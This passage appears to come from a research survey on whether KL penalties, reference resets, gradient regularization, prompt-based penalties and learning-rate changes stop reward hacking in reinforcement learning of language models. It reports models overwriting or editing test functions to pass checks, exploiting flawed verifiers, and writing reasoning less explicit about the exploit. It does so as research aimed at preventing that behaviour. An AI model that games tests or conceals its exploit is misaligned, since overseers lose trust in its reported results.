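Resets gave large gains in three of the four cases and none in the fourth. They did less well on AlpacaFarm, where they scored 17.4% against the fixed penalty's 16.9% for the 0.5B model, but 49.2% against 52.8% for the 3B model.

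Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. In theory, if each round reached its optimum, five rounds with a weight of 0.3 would produce the same policy as one long run with a weight of 0.06. When the researchers compared the two on Pythia 1B, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. No fixed weight they tried did as well as resets at the same divergence from the starting model. Lowering the weight in stages during the run helped, but not as much.

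Unlike Gao and colleagues, these researchers found that a change to the penalty moved the frontier. They attribute this to long rounds, which give the policy time to settle where the proxy is more accurate. To check, they sampled pairs of responses during training, had the gold model label them, and measured how well the proxy predicted the labels. The reward rose quickly at the start of each round. After it leveled off, the proxy's errors decreased, and the next round began from there.

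Resets require many more updates. Rounds of 400 updates did better than shorter ones but were too expensive for regular use. A reset can also preserve an exploit the policy has already learned, as can a restart from a recent checkpoint. The TL;DR results suggest that this drawback did not outweigh the benefits on that task, but they do not cover an exploit like overwriting the tests, which a policy can adopt completely within one round.

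### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on steepness. The gradient shows how the expected reward changes when the weights change slightly, and its length, or norm, is large where a small change has a large effect. The objective becomes, for a strength γ,

E[r(x, y)] − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward. The reasoning is that two nearly identical responses should deserve nearly the same reward. If an extra bracket raises the score sharply, the scorer is probably wrong, and a policy that depends on that bracket is on a narrow peak. A penalty on steepness steers the policy toward broader peaks.

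Ackermann and colleagues give a lower bound on the error that such narrow peaks imply. Suppose two similar responses differ by at most 0.5 points in true reward, but the reward model scores them more than 3 points apart. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would prefer the better one at most 62% of the time, while the reward model predicts at least 95%. The reward model's average loss must then exceed the best possible loss by at least 2 × (0.95 − 0.62)², or about 0.22, times the share of such pairs.

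Computing the penalty exactly would be expensive, so the method estimates it with a second gradient:

1. The policy generates responses, the scorer grades them, and the software computes the usual gradient, g₁.
2. The software shifts the weights by a tiny amount, ε, along that gradient. It leaves the model's input and output layers alone.
3. It computes a second gradient, g₂, at the shifted weights, using the same responses and rewards.
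4. It restores the original weights and updates them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The correction is close to zero if the slope hardly changes between the two points, but if the slope changes sharply, the correction moves the policy toward areas where the slope is gentler. This adds little time compared with generating responses. In one set of mathematics runs, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the correction lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

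Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row of the main comparison. Its advantage on AlpacaFarm was greatest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of the three 1.5B reward models, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization, at 42.4% against 40.2%. After tuning, gradient regularization also had a higher learning rate than the other methods, so the regularizer was not the only difference between the runs.

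A smaller test on TL;DR with Pythia 1B was less favorable to gradient regularization. Its win rate ranged from 47.6% to 58.4% as the regularization strength γ varied, with one seed per value. The best result was below the 62.2% for the tuned KL penalty and the 78.1% for reference resets, although the runs may have differed in length. Drawing fresh responses for the second gradient, as the theory calls for, made the results worse at three of the four strengths.

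On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems whose answers are checked automatically, accuracy was 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it. In the unregularized run, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000. Ackermann and colleagues regard this as reward hacking because the policy kept improving on the easiest questions. But it looks more like ordinary overtraining, because accuracy also fell in three of the four easier groups, and a correct answer to an easy question is a real success.

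Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their theory. It assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one digit can make an answer wrong. The most important gap is that a proxy reward can have a broad peak where the true reward is low. Gradient regularization could then encourage reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. The researchers did not see this happen.

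*SAGE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, reports a case in which a low gradient norm was a bad sign. GRPO had smaller gradients throughout training without a KL penalty than with one. Without the penalty, it also got more training reward but performed much worse in the final evaluation, apparently because the policy had collapsed into a narrow range of behavior with little left to learn.

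An exploit that always works would produce the same signal. Once every response to a prompt uses it, the gradient for that prompt is zero, and gradient regularization has nothing to correct. The paper itself uses the word "mitigates", which is more accurate than "prevents" in its conference listing, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Why the results differ

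The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Algorithm | Penalty is in | Policy | Result of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PPO | Reward | 1.2B | No better at equal divergence |
| Liu and colleagues | GRPO | Loss | 8B | Similar hacking at every weight |
| Çağatan and Akgün | RLOO | Reward | 1B to 6.9B | Stable where an entropy bonus failed |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Variant of GRPO | Loss | 0.5B to 3B | Better with reward models and, at 1.5B, with an AI judge |

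Whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss does not explain why the studies disagree. A penalty in the reward brought no gain for Gao and colleagues but kept Çağatan and Akgün's runs stable. A penalty in the loss failed for Liu and colleagues but helped Ackermann and colleagues. Model size does not explain the disagreement either, since a 1.2B policy gained nothing in one study while 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B policies gained in another.

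The algorithm is a more plausible cause. Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO limits each round of updates much as PPO does. Ackermann and colleagues make only one update per batch, so such a limit never takes effect, and their unpenalized policies lacked a limit that those in the other two studies had. An explicit penalty may help mainly when the algorithm has no such limit, but none of these studies varied the limit and the penalty together on the same task.

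Tuning probably also contributed. Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default settings, while Ackermann and colleagues chose the best of five penalty weights for their two smaller AlpacaFarm models, which gives the penalty some advantage. But they tried only two weights for the 3B model, which showed the largest gain, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Differences in how the studies measured success best explain why their results differ. Gao and colleagues tested whether a penalized policy was better than an unpenalized one at the same divergence. Liu and colleagues tested whether the gold judge's score still fell. In the GSM8K experiment, Ackermann and colleagues compared accuracy at the end of training, when the unpenalized policy had long been exploiting the judge. A penalty that merely held the policy at an earlier point would look very good in that comparison but would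 show no benefit under Gao and colleagues' measure. The jump in accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5% is therefore consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping.

The AlpacaFarm gains are harder to explain this way, because every run there stopped early. They are the best evidence in these studies that a KL penalty can produce a better policy than early stopping alone. But the researchers did not compare those runs at equal divergence, and they repeated the full process only for the 1.5B model. The unpenalized policies may also have moved so fast that the available checkpoints missed their peak.

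## In theory, when can a KL penalty keep an exploit rare?

The penalized objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how common an exploit would become if training reached the best possible policy. In this calculation, the same penalty can keep an exploit rare on one problem and let it dominate on another.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, the operator wants the probabilities π(y) that maximize

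Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this by rewriting the objective. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into

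β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about which responses are good and the reward as evidence that updates it.

### A worked example

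Suppose the reference model produces an exploit 0.1% of the time, and the exploit earns 3 points more than a failed attempt. These figures are close to those in the LeetCode experiments of Wong and colleagues. The table shows how often the best policy uses the exploit, first on a problem where only the exploit earns the reward, then on one where the reference model also produces an honest solution 10% of the time.

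| β | exp(3/β) | Exploit, no honest solution | Exploit, with honest solution | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% | 0.7% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 29% | 1.0% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 22,026 | 96% | 1.0% | 99% |

When an honest solution is available, the exploit stays at or below 1% however weak the penalty becomes. Both responses earn 3 points, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the honest solution remains 100 times as likely as the exploit. On a problem the model cannot solve, the only alternatives to the exploit are failures, so the exploit makes up nearly all responses once the penalty is weak enough. If the model could not solve 30% of the training problems, the policy would use the exploit on about 29% of all problems at β = 0.3.

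The threshold is the value of β at which the KL penalty equals the reward. A policy that always used the exploit would diverge from the reference model by log(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, and earn 3 points, so the reward exceeds the penalty if β is below about 3/6.9 = 0.43. Always giving the honest solution produces a divergence of only 2.3 nats, so its reward exceeds the penalty if β is below 1.3. Between these values, the penalty can limit the exploit while still allowing substantial honest learning, but the transition is gradual. To keep the exploit below 1% on unsolvable problems, the operator would need a β of about 1.3, and the honest solution would then reach only 53% on solvable ones.

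The right β also varies from problem to problem, but an operator normally uses one β for the whole dataset. Dymetman calculates that, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a 90% success rate requires β = 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, but β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

Operators also tend to choose KL weights far below these thresholds. With β = 0.04, as in Singhal and colleagues' runs, a 3-point reward multiplies a response's odds relative to a zero-reward response by e⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10³². At the optimum, a penalty this weak gives no practical protection against exploits on problems the model cannot solve.

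*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about automatic checks that make random mistakes. Without a KL penalty, training ends with either all good or all bad answers, depending on whether the check accepts good answers more often than bad ones. Any positive β keeps the share of bad answers below 100%, but that share can get arbitrarily close to 100% as β shrinks.

### Can the reference model be trusted to make exploits rare?

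The penalty works best if the reference model almost never produces the exploit. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator of careful people has to assign some probability to cheating in unfamiliar situations, even if those people would not cheat.

Their proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and favors those with short descriptions. Every hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. Past data cannot rule out the twin because it fits them equally well. If describing the twin takes only 10 more bits, it has at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing behavior a probability of about 0.1%, and a policy could adopt that behavior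 with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 6.9 nats. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are still new, which happens extremely slowly.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, but Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. They found that Mixtral tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviors, and that the policy exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The argument is most worrying for short, simple exploits, such as a test function that does nothing.

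### Why training may not reach the optimum

Training can end with more or less of an exploit than the formula predicts. If the exploit has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the policy will never sample it and so never learn it. The penalty isn't what keeps the exploit out, since the best policy at β = 0.04 would use it almost always.

Dymetman describes two reasons why training can miss the optimum. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may settle on a different policy even though the network could represent the best one. A small example shows both. Each response is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the check accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot directly make the last token match the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability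 on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The optimal policy would have kept all nine in their original proportions.

When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, it could represent the optimum, but it still collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Starting from a policy trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

This weakens the reassuring half of the worked example, where the formula keeps the honest solution 100 times as likely as the exploit. Actual training may instead push the model toward whichever is easier to learn, and an exploit that works on every problem may be easier to learn than a different solution for each one.

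### When one problem teaches the policy to cheat on another

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning on one prompt changes its responses to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough for them to calculate the probability of every response exactly.

They used the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with the 100 strings from 00 to 99 as possible answers. A transformer with 101,706 parameters learned to give the correct answer 44% of the time. For each problem, the automatic check accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer, so the number of mistakes in the check was the same in every run. In some runs every problem had a different planted answer. In others, groups of problems shared one, and the largest group included all 64 problems.

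The paper first derives from the formula that, for every positive β, the best policy has the same share of wrong answers among its accepted answers as the reference model on each problem. That share averaged 12.8% in the reference model. A higher or lower share after training would therefore be due to the training process.

The shared weights pulled the share in both directions:

1. On a problem where the check accepts the wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely.
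2. On a problem where the check rejects it, training makes it less likely, because it scores below the policy's average.
3. Both updates change the same weights, so each affects the answer's probability on other problems too.

A wrong answer therefore tends to become more likely if it is accepted on most problems and less likely if it is accepted on few. Roughly, training pushes an answer's probability up when the share of that probability on problems where the answer is accepted exceeds the policy's current pass rate. Because the pass rate rises during training, an answer can become more likely early on and less likely later. Li and colleagues caution that this rule captures only one of several effects of similar size.

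When each of the 64 problems had its own planted wrong answer, the share of wrong answers fell from 12.8% to 2.5%. When all 64 had the same one, the share averaged 16.0%, but it ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten seeds, so this is not clear evidence of growth. With the learning rate tripled, however, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. It also rose by 66 points under GRPO. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the difference between using the same wrong answer and using separate ones disappeared.

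A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the original 12.8%. This helps when training would otherwise spread the wrong answer. But when each problem had its own wrong answer, training removed the errors without a penalty, and adding one preserved them. Li and colleagues found that raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The pattern also affects which mistakes in a check are most worth fixing. In another experiment, the model had learned both a shared wrong answer and a separate one for each problem. Both repairs eliminated the same number of mistakes, but removing the shared answer from the check led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the 64 separate ones led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

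Overwriting the tests resembles the shared wrong answer because it works on every problem. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why cheating spread so far in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, but they have not tested the idea on a language model. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, each exploit was a single two-digit string planted before reinforcement learning, so the policy did not have to discover it.

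### The cost of a strong penalty

With a reward of 1 and β = 0.3, the formula lets the odds of a correct answer grow at most 28-fold. A problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time can reach 76%, but one that it solves 1% of the time can reach only 22%. A strong penalty therefore holds back learning most on the hardest problems.

In a language model, the harm from a KL penalty varied greatly by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with automatic checks and compared KL penalties with replay, a method that rehearses correct solutions from earlier in training. On a task called MathIR, the model trained with a penalty of 0.3 solved 20.7% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for replay. On another task, PantryPlan, the same penalty reached 82.5%, slightly above replay's 79.7%, and kept the solutions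 more varied. The starting model's solutions to PantryPlan were already diverse, so staying close to it did less harm.

### Reward models with extreme errors

So far we have assumed that the exploit earns a fixed reward, but a reward model's scores may have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the KL penalty's effect depends on how often the error is extremely large.

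A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the chance falls at least exponentially, the distribution is light-tailed. According to the theorem, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies earn arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy may earn no more true reward than the reference model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

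The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives a response with an enormous reward. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference model. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising that rate to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the rate of rewards above a million to once in 100,000 responses also adds at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

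The trick doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, each of these policies has a KL divergence of about 10 nats, because more extreme rewards are so much rarer that targeting them doesn't reduce the divergence. With a heavy tail, the formula for the best policy also doesn't apply, since Z is infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, weakening the penalty is safe in the end. If the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

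To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 more written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out more extreme errors.

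Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true reward. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then mostly go to mediocre responses that the model overrates, and strong optimization will favor those. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

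They do not expect training to find their theorem's low-divergence policies in most cases. They say the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow. An upper limit on the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but an exploit can still take over, as the one in the worked example did while earning only 3 points.

### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

In tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller for diabetes patients, whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that every action looks normal and a KL penalty on actions stays small, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

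They propose penalizing the difference in occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions a policy encounters over time. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does something the reference policy rarely does. In the worked example, raising the exploit's frequency from 0.1% to 96% gives a KL divergence of 6.5 nats, about three times as much as raising the honest solution's from 10% to 96%. The square root of the χ² divergence, which their method penalizes, is about ten times as large for the exploit as for the honest solution.

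Their main theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For a policy that visits nothing outside that range,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is certain to be better than the reference policy. A better proxy has a higher ρ and needs a weaker penalty. The theorem does not promise that any policy will make the right-hand side positive, and the operator has to estimate ρ without seeing the true reward.

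The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

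The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst outcomes, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the policy learned almost nothing useful. Penalizing both states and actions allowed real improvement in all four tasks. The results for each method use the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, which an operator would not normally have.

For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, the distinction disappears, because the whole response counts as a single action. On a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tested only the change from KL to χ², and the true reward rose slightly, from 16.81 to 16.94. They expect the distinction to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools, where an action changes what the model sees next.

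Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence applied to states has the same weakness with heavy-tailed rewards. The χ² version is more robust. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the χ² divergence is about 100t, so it rises as the policy aims for more extreme rewards, while the KL divergence falls toward zero.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that the method gives only a weak guarantee in the worst case. They instead train the policy against the least favorable true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This leads to a similar objective with a modified χ² penalty, and they report better worst-case results in all their test environments. Their analysis also shows that the correlation assumption does not constrain the true reward in states that the reference policy never visits. An exploit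 that takes the policy into such a state could therefore be arbitrarily harmful without contradicting the assumption.

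## Does a KL penalty stop a model from exploiting a loophole in an automatic check?

KL penalties at commonly used strengths have not stopped language models from exploiting automatic checks. In coding experiments with penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.02, the models still learned the exploit. A much heavier penalty kept a tiny arithmetic model's exploit rate at its starting level, but also reduced its accuracy. The lowest hacking rates come from a different penalty, which applies to how the model processes the prompt and not to its response.

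### The test-overwriting environment

Wong and colleagues designed their coding environment so that the exploit would arise without encouragement. They took medium and hard LeetCode problems and dropped those that Qwen3-4B solved on all 16 attempts. This left 1,230 problems, which the model solved about 20% of the time. They didn't mention in the prompt that a solution can replace the test function.

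During training, that function is always called run_tests(). In the final evaluation, the researchers give it one of eleven other names, such as verify_answer(). A model that had only learned to write run_tests() would gain nothing from doing so in that evaluation, so the final hacking rate measures how often the model uses the more general strategy of replacing whichever function the prompt names.

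In the first version of the environment, in 2025, use of the exploit rose sharply after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked the tests on 79% of problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests, which brought the total share of problems with overwritten tests to about 93%.

The 2026 runs were longer, at 400 steps, and used ten seeds. Without any added intervention, exploits eventually outnumbered correct solutions in all ten. These runs all had a KL penalty (β = 0.001), although they are usually read as a baseline with no remedy. The medical and biography environments used the same penalty weight, and the models learned to hack the reward there too.

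Wong and colleagues tuned their settings for performance and then froze them, so no reported run varied the KL weight β. The experiment shows that a weight of 0.001 is too weak to prevent the exploit in this environment. It doesn't show whether that weight delayed the exploit, or what a weight of 0.1 would have done. Problem difficulty also mattered, since only 60% of runs hacked when the training problems were easier and the penalty was the same.

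In the filtering experiment, the researchers kept the KL penalty on the responses they filtered out. The penalty therefore acted alone on successful exploits, pulling the policy back toward its original behavior, but the exploit still became common in four of ten runs.

### Runs with and without a penalty

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared otherwise identical runs with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.02), a comparison missing from the LeetCode runs. They trained two open 32-billion-parameter models, from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on coding problems with three known exploits. The prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. They used three seeds for Olmo and one for Qwen.

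The models learned to hack the tests both with and without the KL penalty. The penalty also made their written reasoning less explicit about the exploit.

This was a hard test for a KL penalty. The researchers selected problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so the exploits were almost the only way to earn the reward. Each exploit also worked on every problem. Because the prompt described the exploits, they may have been more likely under the reference model than exploits a model has to discover, which would have reduced their KL penalty. The penalty was also light, contributing about 2% to 3% of the total loss. Golechha, Black and Bloom call the work preliminary, and they tested only one nonzero weight, so the results don't show how the outcome depends on β.

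*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 on Countdown code, the number puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues in which a model can edit its own test file. The models first learned from example outputs, then trained with reinforcement learning and a penalty meant to keep them near that starting point. At all three weights, they ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. The paper's own method, VARL, which uses human demonstrations as well as the automatic check, reduced cheating to 1%. VARL also used a KL penalty of 0.001, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

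The paper's explanation is that the KL penalty works on tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole response. A cheating response can reuse many of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one, which keeps its divergence low. This is partly right. The log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

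A KL penalty summed over every token covers the whole response, but the sum can be small even when behavior changes drastically. If the reference model starts to rewrite the test file once in 1,000 responses, and from there continues just as the trained policy would, then a policy that always rewrites the file diverges from the reference by only 6.9 nats, however long the response is. At β = 0.01, the penalty subtracts only 0.07 points from the reward. Learning to solve harder problems may require changes at many more places in the response, and so may incur a larger penalty than cheating does.

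### A stronger penalty in a small model

Li and colleagues tested much heavier penalties in their multiplication model, using six values of the penalty weight β and ten seeds for each. When each problem had its own planted wrong answer, β = 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at its starting level but lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

The sweep provides weaker evidence about the case that worries operators, in which one exploit works everywhere and takes over. Li and colleagues ran the sweep at a learning rate of 0.001, where the shared wrong answer barely spread on average even without a penalty. The sweep did not cover the tripled learning rate, where that answer took over, and the GRPO runs had no KL term. It is therefore unknown whether a strong penalty would have contained the exploit in either setting.

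Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5B model on mathematics using an automatic check that rewarded correct answers and correct formatting separately. Without regularization, the model focused too much on formatting, which was easier, and the researchers regard this as a kind of reward hacking. It was still more accurate than the model trained with a KL penalty.

### Penalizing the prompt instead of the response

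*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes moving the penalty from the response to the prompt. A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in a text, including positions in the prompt, where the next token is already fixed. Reinforcement learning normally ignores those predictions. Prompt KL regularization uses them as follows:

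1. The policy and the frozen reference model both process the prompt.
2. At each position in the prompt, the software measures the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token.
3. It adds a penalty based on these divergences to the training loss.
4. The response carries no such penalty, so the policy can change its answers as much as the reward encourages it to.

In the paper's tests on three reward hacking tasks of different sizes, the method kept hacking below 3%, whereas standard training led to rates of up to 100%. Accuracy on the real task was at least as high as with standard training. The method doesn't change the reward or the environment, so the operator doesn't have to know what the loophole is.

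Under the proposed mechanism, a model learns to hack by changing how it represents the task internally, starting while it processes the prompt. For example, it might come to treat a LeetCode problem as a request for a test function that passes before it has written any code. If the penalty keeps the model's processing of the prompt close to the original model's, the exploit should be harder to learn.

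Two further experiments support this account. The first used activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations as it runs. Steering at the prompt tokens gave better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy than steering at the response tokens. The second experiment swapped the activations that two models had computed for the same prompt. This could transfer reward hacking from one model to the other, and could also reduce it.

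A result from Khalifa and colleagues fits this picture, although it concerns the wording of the prompt and not activations. During training, they added a sentence to their number puzzle's prompt telling the model that the test would pass perfectly if it made no errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost 100% of the time with that sentence present. Cheating nearly disappeared when the researchers removed it for testing, so what the models had learned depended heavily on the prompt.

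However, this method doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid the exploit, because a policy could match the reference model's predictions on every token of the prompt and still overwrite the tests every time. Limiting the response's divergence does limit the exploit. For example, a policy that stays within 1 nat of the reference model can't raise an exploit's rate from 0.1% to more than about 22%. The prompt penalty also acts on representations only indirectly, since two networks can make the same predictions with different activations. It presumably works because the same weights process the prompt and write the response, so it is hard for training to change one without the other.

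That link may be weaker in some settings. An agent often discovers a loophole partway through a long task, in a file or an error message that was not in its prompt. A penalty on the original prompt might then do little. And if the reference model already uses an exploit frequently, the policy would not need to change how it processes the prompt to use it too.

### How strong the penalty was, and what it constrained

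Comparing the penalties with the rewards makes the failures in coding tasks less surprising. GRPO, of which UK AISI used a close variant, rescales the rewards within each group. If the responses in a group earn exactly two different rewards, the rescaled values are at least 2 apart. Dividing that gap by β gives the divergence at which the penalty would cancel the advantage of a successful exploit over a failed attempt. Li and colleagues used an unscaled reward of 1, so their gap is 1.

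| Study | β | Gap in reward | Divergence needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.001 | At least 2 | At least 2,000 nats |
| UK AISI | 0.02 | At least 2 | At least 100 nats |
| Li and colleagues | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 nats |

An exploit that starts with a probability of 0.1% may need only 6.9 nats of KL divergence to reach 100%. The first two penalties were therefore probably far too weak to offset the exploit's gain in reward, as the closed-form optimum would also predict. For GRPO's penalty to offset that gain at 6.9 nats, β would have to be about 0.3. None of the coding experiments used a β close to that, so they do not rule out that a KL penalty could work. They do suggest that an effective penalty would have to be strong enough to slow legitimate learning considerably.

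Prompt KL regularization doesn't penalize the response, so it can't work by penalizing the exploit itself. If the proposed mechanism is right, it works by constraining a change the policy needs in order to learn the exploit. Results from the control tasks of Laidlaw and colleagues fit this explanation, since penalizing the states a policy reached worked better than penalizing its actions alone. In some of those tasks, they had difficulty finding any weight for the action penalty that both prevented reward hacking and allowed real improvement. The χ² version of their penalty was also less sensitive to the choice of weight than the KL version.

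A direct test would train the same model in the LeetCode environment with response penalties from 0.001 to about 1, and with a prompt penalty, using several seeds for each. If a response penalty near 0.3 kept the exploit rare while the model still learned to solve more problems, that would mean the earlier penalties failed because they were too weak. If it suppressed both the exploit and the learning, the case for penalizing the prompt instead would be much stronger.

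## Does a lower learning rate do more than postpone the exploit?

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller but, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't change what training maximizes, so there is no obvious reason it should prevent an exploit that earns reward. In the available experiments, language models weren't trained long enough at lower rates to show whether lowering the rate does more than delay the exploit. In one very small model, though, the learning rate did change how common the exploit eventually became.

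### The same path in more steps

In its simplest form, each training step changes the policy's weights θ to

θ + h∇J(θ)

where h is the learning rate and the gradient ∇J points in the direction in which the expected proxy reward J rises fastest. If h is small, the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next, so two steps at h/2 end almost where one step at h does. As h shrinks, the steps approach a continuous path called gradient flow, and the learning rate only sets how fast the policy moves along it. Halving the rate then doubles the number of steps to every point on the path, including the point where the exploit takes over.

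Suppose an exploit starts at 0.1% of responses and each training step adds 0.07 to its log-odds. The log-odds must rise by 6.9 for the exploit to reach 50%, which takes about 100 steps, or about 200 at half the learning rate. By then, the policy in the slower run has learned as much about the real task as the policy in the faster run had at step 100, so the operator could have had the same policy by stopping the faster run after half as many steps.

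Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use gradient flow to work out when an exploit spreads. They assume an automatic check that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, the exploits. If q is the share of accepted responses that are exploits, q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, exploits and rejected responses. The product is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct responses. The squared term is never negative and tends to grow with q, so an exploit can spread faster as it becomes more common. The learning rate does not appear in the condition. Lowering it slows changes in exploits and correct responses by the same factor, but cannot turn growth into decline.

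Operators often lower the learning rate without adding steps, so the run may end before the exploit becomes common. Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. A word that appeared in 1.56% of stories before training reached half of them after 18 steps, and one that started at 0.31% took 45 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, was at 47.7% and still rising when the run ended at step 100. At half the learning rate, "Tuesday" might still have been so rare at step 100 that the exploit went unnoticed.

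### Why the path may change

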